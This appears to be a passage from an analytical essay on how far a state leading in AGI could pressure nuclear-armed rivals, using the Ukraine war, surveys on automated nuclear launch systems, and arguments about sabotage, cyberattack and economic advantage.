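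A rival would also notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors and have years to respond. Winter-Levy is more worried about advances that nobody can see. If AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data that American intelligence already collects, Russia or China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the Navy was quite good at tracking these submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

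Cyberattack is the other big uncertainty. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a rival's warning system, but thinks it might confuse or delay it, and cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws. An hour's delay could matter a great deal if the leading state used it to hunt for submarines and missile trucks. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, and some forces can retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

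Pimpale also thinks accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to it. That estimate looks optimistic because Russia keeps some of its command posts and forces near cities, but he is right that the objection depends partly on the number of dead.

A partly successful strike might still tempt some leaders. Academics mostly hold that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is pointless, because the rest would be devastating. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. By CSIS's 2023 estimate, a tenth of Russia's deployed warheads would be about 170, still enough to ruin most large American cities. Cutting the arsenal by 90 percent would therefore reduce D by much less than 90 percent.

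None of this settles what a superintelligence could do. Fearon objects that people can no longer discuss policy sensibly if they may credit AGI with any power that physics allows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Both points are fair. AI of roughly human ability, even running as millions of copies, seems unlikely to eliminate the large, well-hidden arsenal of a rival that keeps adapting. Nobody has good grounds for confidence about AI far beyond that level. A smaller arsenal, such as North Korea's, would be in danger sooner than Russia's.

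### How a weaker state might restore its threat

A state that feared for its arsenal could act early, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to consider some very dangerous measures. It could let more junior officers launch weapons, so that killing the president would not prevent a launch. It could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and disrupt the world's climate, which no missile shield could prevent. Or it could build a "dead hand" system that retaliates without a decision by the leadership.

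The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter, which *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Russia may still have a version of it.

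Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether handing that last decision to a computer would make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war can always change his mind, and his opponent knows it. A computer would launch even if that were suicidal, unless someone had programmed it not to. In their experiment about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. In one version he keeps the decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect the attack. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

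| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to cross the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher if automated | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No statistically clear difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% for both | 9 points lower if automated |

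The second public survey left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which made it a harder test. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order.

Oddly, the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, because nobody can reason with a computer, or that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. In the earlier version of the paper, they reported that the MPs already put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Most of the MPs' fear was there before Putin made any explicit threat, as one would expect if Russia's nuclear arsenal matters more than the wording of its threats.

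The experiment also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system is switched on. Real governments would not have that confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state would be unlikely to let others inspect its source code and would have every reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest", and many of the people surveyed were still willing to defend Estonia.

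Automation also probably would not solve the weaker state's main problem. The scenario is about an aggressor whose threat is hard to believe. A state facing invasion by an AGI leader would have less trouble convincing others that it would fight back, but would worry about whether it still could. An automatic system would help if the leader killed the weaker state's commanders or cut their communications, but it would be useless if the leader had found the weaker state's submarines. A state behind in AI would also be trusting its survival to software that a more capable opponent might learn to deceive.

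In the first survey, members of the public rated the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher with automation, though the MPs saw no clear difference. The United States has a law calling for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 not to let AI make such decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Russia has made no such pledge. Rendall and colleagues think automation would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

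### What would the rival consider vital?

Russia did not use nuclear weapons when it lost the city of Kherson, or when Ukraine attacked Crimea, Kursk and Russian refineries, so a state will evidently start a nuclear war over far fewer things than it calls vital.

A state that leads in AGI could therefore probably take more from a rival than the rival's official statements suggest. But it would be hard to know where to stop, and NATO has not found that point with Russia.

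Goldstein and Salib conclude that an AGI leader could use the space below that threshold to win proxy wars. Its rivals could still protect their own territory through nuclear deterrence, but they would lose much of their influence elsewhere. If China led in AGI, for example, the United States could hardly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the point with Ukraine, since American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading a country on which American survival did not depend.

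This is persuasive up to a point, but the war fits two of their claims badly. They write that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, but Russian officials have mentioned them hundreds of times. They also expect the side with stronger conventional forces to win such wars. NATO is far stronger than Russia, yet the side it supports has not won after almost five years.

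A state that leads in AGI might do better than NATO did, because many of NATO's limits, such as the shortage of shells and interceptors, had little to do with nuclear weapons. AGI could ease such shortages by speeding up design and production. Fearon partly concedes this when he suggests that AGI's most important military effect may be on the arms industry. But he adds that a country would still have to settle contracts, budgets and rival interests before it could build anything. Europe's arguments over who should pay for shells, for example, would have lasted just as long with better engineering advice.

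But a leader that removed those limits would reach the nuclear limit sooner. A proxy with unlimited interceptors, drones and shells would be more likely to make the opposing army collapse, the outcome that most worried American officials in 2022. Goldstein and Salib write that the leader could pick proxy fights "with impunity". That seems right for fights the leader wins slowly, or fights over places the rival could accept losing.

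A rival may also see the lead itself as a threat to its survival, before the leader has demanded anything. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this. They expect states to sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country a strategic monopoly, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They think fear of sabotage could deter such projects, as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. If so, the limit on superior power applies while a state is still building its lead, and restricts how large that lead can safely become.

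Rendall and colleagues are not sure that rivals would go to war over this. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks on AI projects might not work, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Russia's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that rivals would attack preventively. It complained for years that Western factories, satellites and training bases were sustaining Ukraine's army, but it did not openly attack them on NATO soil.

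### Pressure that does not raise nuclear risk

Sanctions on Russia carried little nuclear risk but achieved little politically. Winter-Levy makes the same point about North Korea, whose economy is about a thousandth the size of the American and South Korean economies combined. He calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against nuclear powers very mixed, and thinks even that is generous.

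An AGI leader would have stronger tools. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a state's critical infrastructure while leaving its nuclear forces alone. They classify such an attack as subnuclear, but a government that lost its power grid, banks and hospitals in an afternoon could reasonably think its existence was under threat. Russia's doctrine already allows a nuclear response to conventional attacks that pose only a "critical threat" to its sovereignty. The weapon might also disable systems that the nuclear forces rely on, whether or not the attacker intended it.

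A state that leads in AGI will generally have difficulty finding a safe way to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival will give up something vital only under extreme pressure, and extreme pressure is a reason to consider using nuclear weapons. The best counterexample is Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries, which did serious damage without a nuclear response. But the damage built up over years, and it has not made Putin give up any of his aims.

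Influence operations may be a more promising tool for both sides. Fearon expects AGI to make it easier to spread distrust inside another country. He worries more about this and about terrorists with biological weapons than about one state dominating the rest. If nobody can trace a campaign, the victim has no clear occasion to make a nuclear threat. Such a campaign is also cheap enough for the weaker state to use against the leader.

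### How much risk would the leader accept?

NATO governments refused to fight Russia over Ukraine but accepted a good deal of nuclear risk to arm Ukraine. They made that judgement about a country most of them did not consider vital. A state that leads in AGI might value its goal far more highly. If it thought nuclear use was only ten times as bad as losing the contest over AGI, it would accept up to 10 percentage points of added risk of nuclear use to avoid losing, a hundred times as much as the cautious donor in the earlier example.

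People who expect AGI to decide who runs the world may reason this way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

In both cases, however, the United States did not attack. For several years after 1945 it had the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, as the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not impose its will on Moscow. Winter-Levy attributes this to political and moral limits. American leaders did not think the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war. The bombs of the 1940s were also few and much weaker than later ones, so the monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than the word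 suggests.

He also thinks uncertainty is a reason for caution. Leaders know roughly what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad it would be if another country got AGI first. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would presumably wonder whether the system was right, and could not test it without starting the war. In October 2022 American officials had real intercepts and a specific estimate, and they still did not know how far to trust the estimate.

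All of this evidence comes from democracies, and mostly from one of them. Putin has accepted losses that Western leaders would not have, and a state that leads in AGI might also accept more nuclear risk if its government were like his.

### Where the comparison with Ukraine breaks down

NATO put pressure on Russia through a third country. An AGI leader that pressed its rival directly would threaten things the rival cares about more than Russia cares about the Donbas, and the leader's own cities would be the obvious targets for retaliation. For both reasons, the limit on how far it could push would be tighter than NATO's was in Ukraine. The leader would also have no partner like Ukraine, which invaded Kursk without asking and so found out, at its own risk, what Russia would tolerate. But the leader may have more at stake in a direct contest than NATO had in Ukraine, which would loosen that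 limit.

A single government could also move faster than a coalition because it would not have to bargain with allies, as NATO and EU governments did over tanks and sanctions. An AGI leader acting alone would therefore probably be bolder than NATO was over weapons and trade. There is less reason to expect a difference over direct combat, since every NATO government was free to send troops and none openly did. A lone leader also could not let a bolder ally go first and see how the adversary reacts, as Washington could when British missiles hit Crimea before it had to decide about its own.

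The biggest difference may be speed, because Washington often had months to watch how Russia reacted to one step before taking the next. A leader whose advantage might soon disappear would risk losing it by waiting that long. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts China's open models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, and notes that armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage in battle. On those figures, a lead in AI models would often be gone before armed forces could use it. Espionage could shorten the lead further, as Rendall and colleagues mention.

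If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could matter much more. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader gains capabilities faster than its rivals can protect their arsenals. When it does, its rivals are vulnerable for a time, and the leader knows that the opportunity will pass. The leader would then have reason to skip the small steps that kept the risk manageable in Ukraine. Rapid progress therefore weakens the bound and makes testing it more dangerous. Armies and governments would still need time to check that such a capability worked and to plan around it, which gives its rivals some protection.

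Russia also never had to doubt that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. This probably helped keep the war limited, because Putin could lose a city or ten bombers without fearing for his deterrent. A rival that expected AGI to expose its submarines would have less reason for restraint. The American alarm over Ukraine's attack on Russia's early-warning radars hints at this danger. If AGI could disarm the rival, nuclear threats would no longer limit what the leader could do. That limit would remain if AGI only appeared able to disarm the rival, but both sides would be closer to nuclear war.

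Beliefs about AGI could do a lot of damage even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks that countries take in adding AI to their nuclear systems. Nuclear arsenals are already changing for reasons other than AGI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia upgrading their forces to fill gaps they see in their deterrence. Each upgrade makes the country that carries it out harder to disarm with AGI, and gives the other two a new worry.

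Finally, an AGI leader could gain much without confronting its rival. The war in Ukraine was over territory, so one side's gain was the other's loss. A country whose economy grew several times faster than everyone else's could sell better medicines and machines, lend money and attract allies, none of which would give its rival a plausible reason to threaten nuclear war. NATO made its largest clear gain from the war in this way, when Finland and Sweden chose to join. Russia had invaded Ukraine partly to keep NATO away from its borders, but it did not use force to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has, so the leader's economic advantage could keep growing for years while the nuclear balance stayed the same.

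Bounded superiority does not apply to gains like these, because the leader isn't threatening anything its rival would risk nuclear war to protect. The rival would keep its territory and its regime but might have little say in anything else. Russia has been in a mild version of this position since 2022. Its nuclear weapons have not won back its European energy customers or ended its dependence on Chinese electronics.
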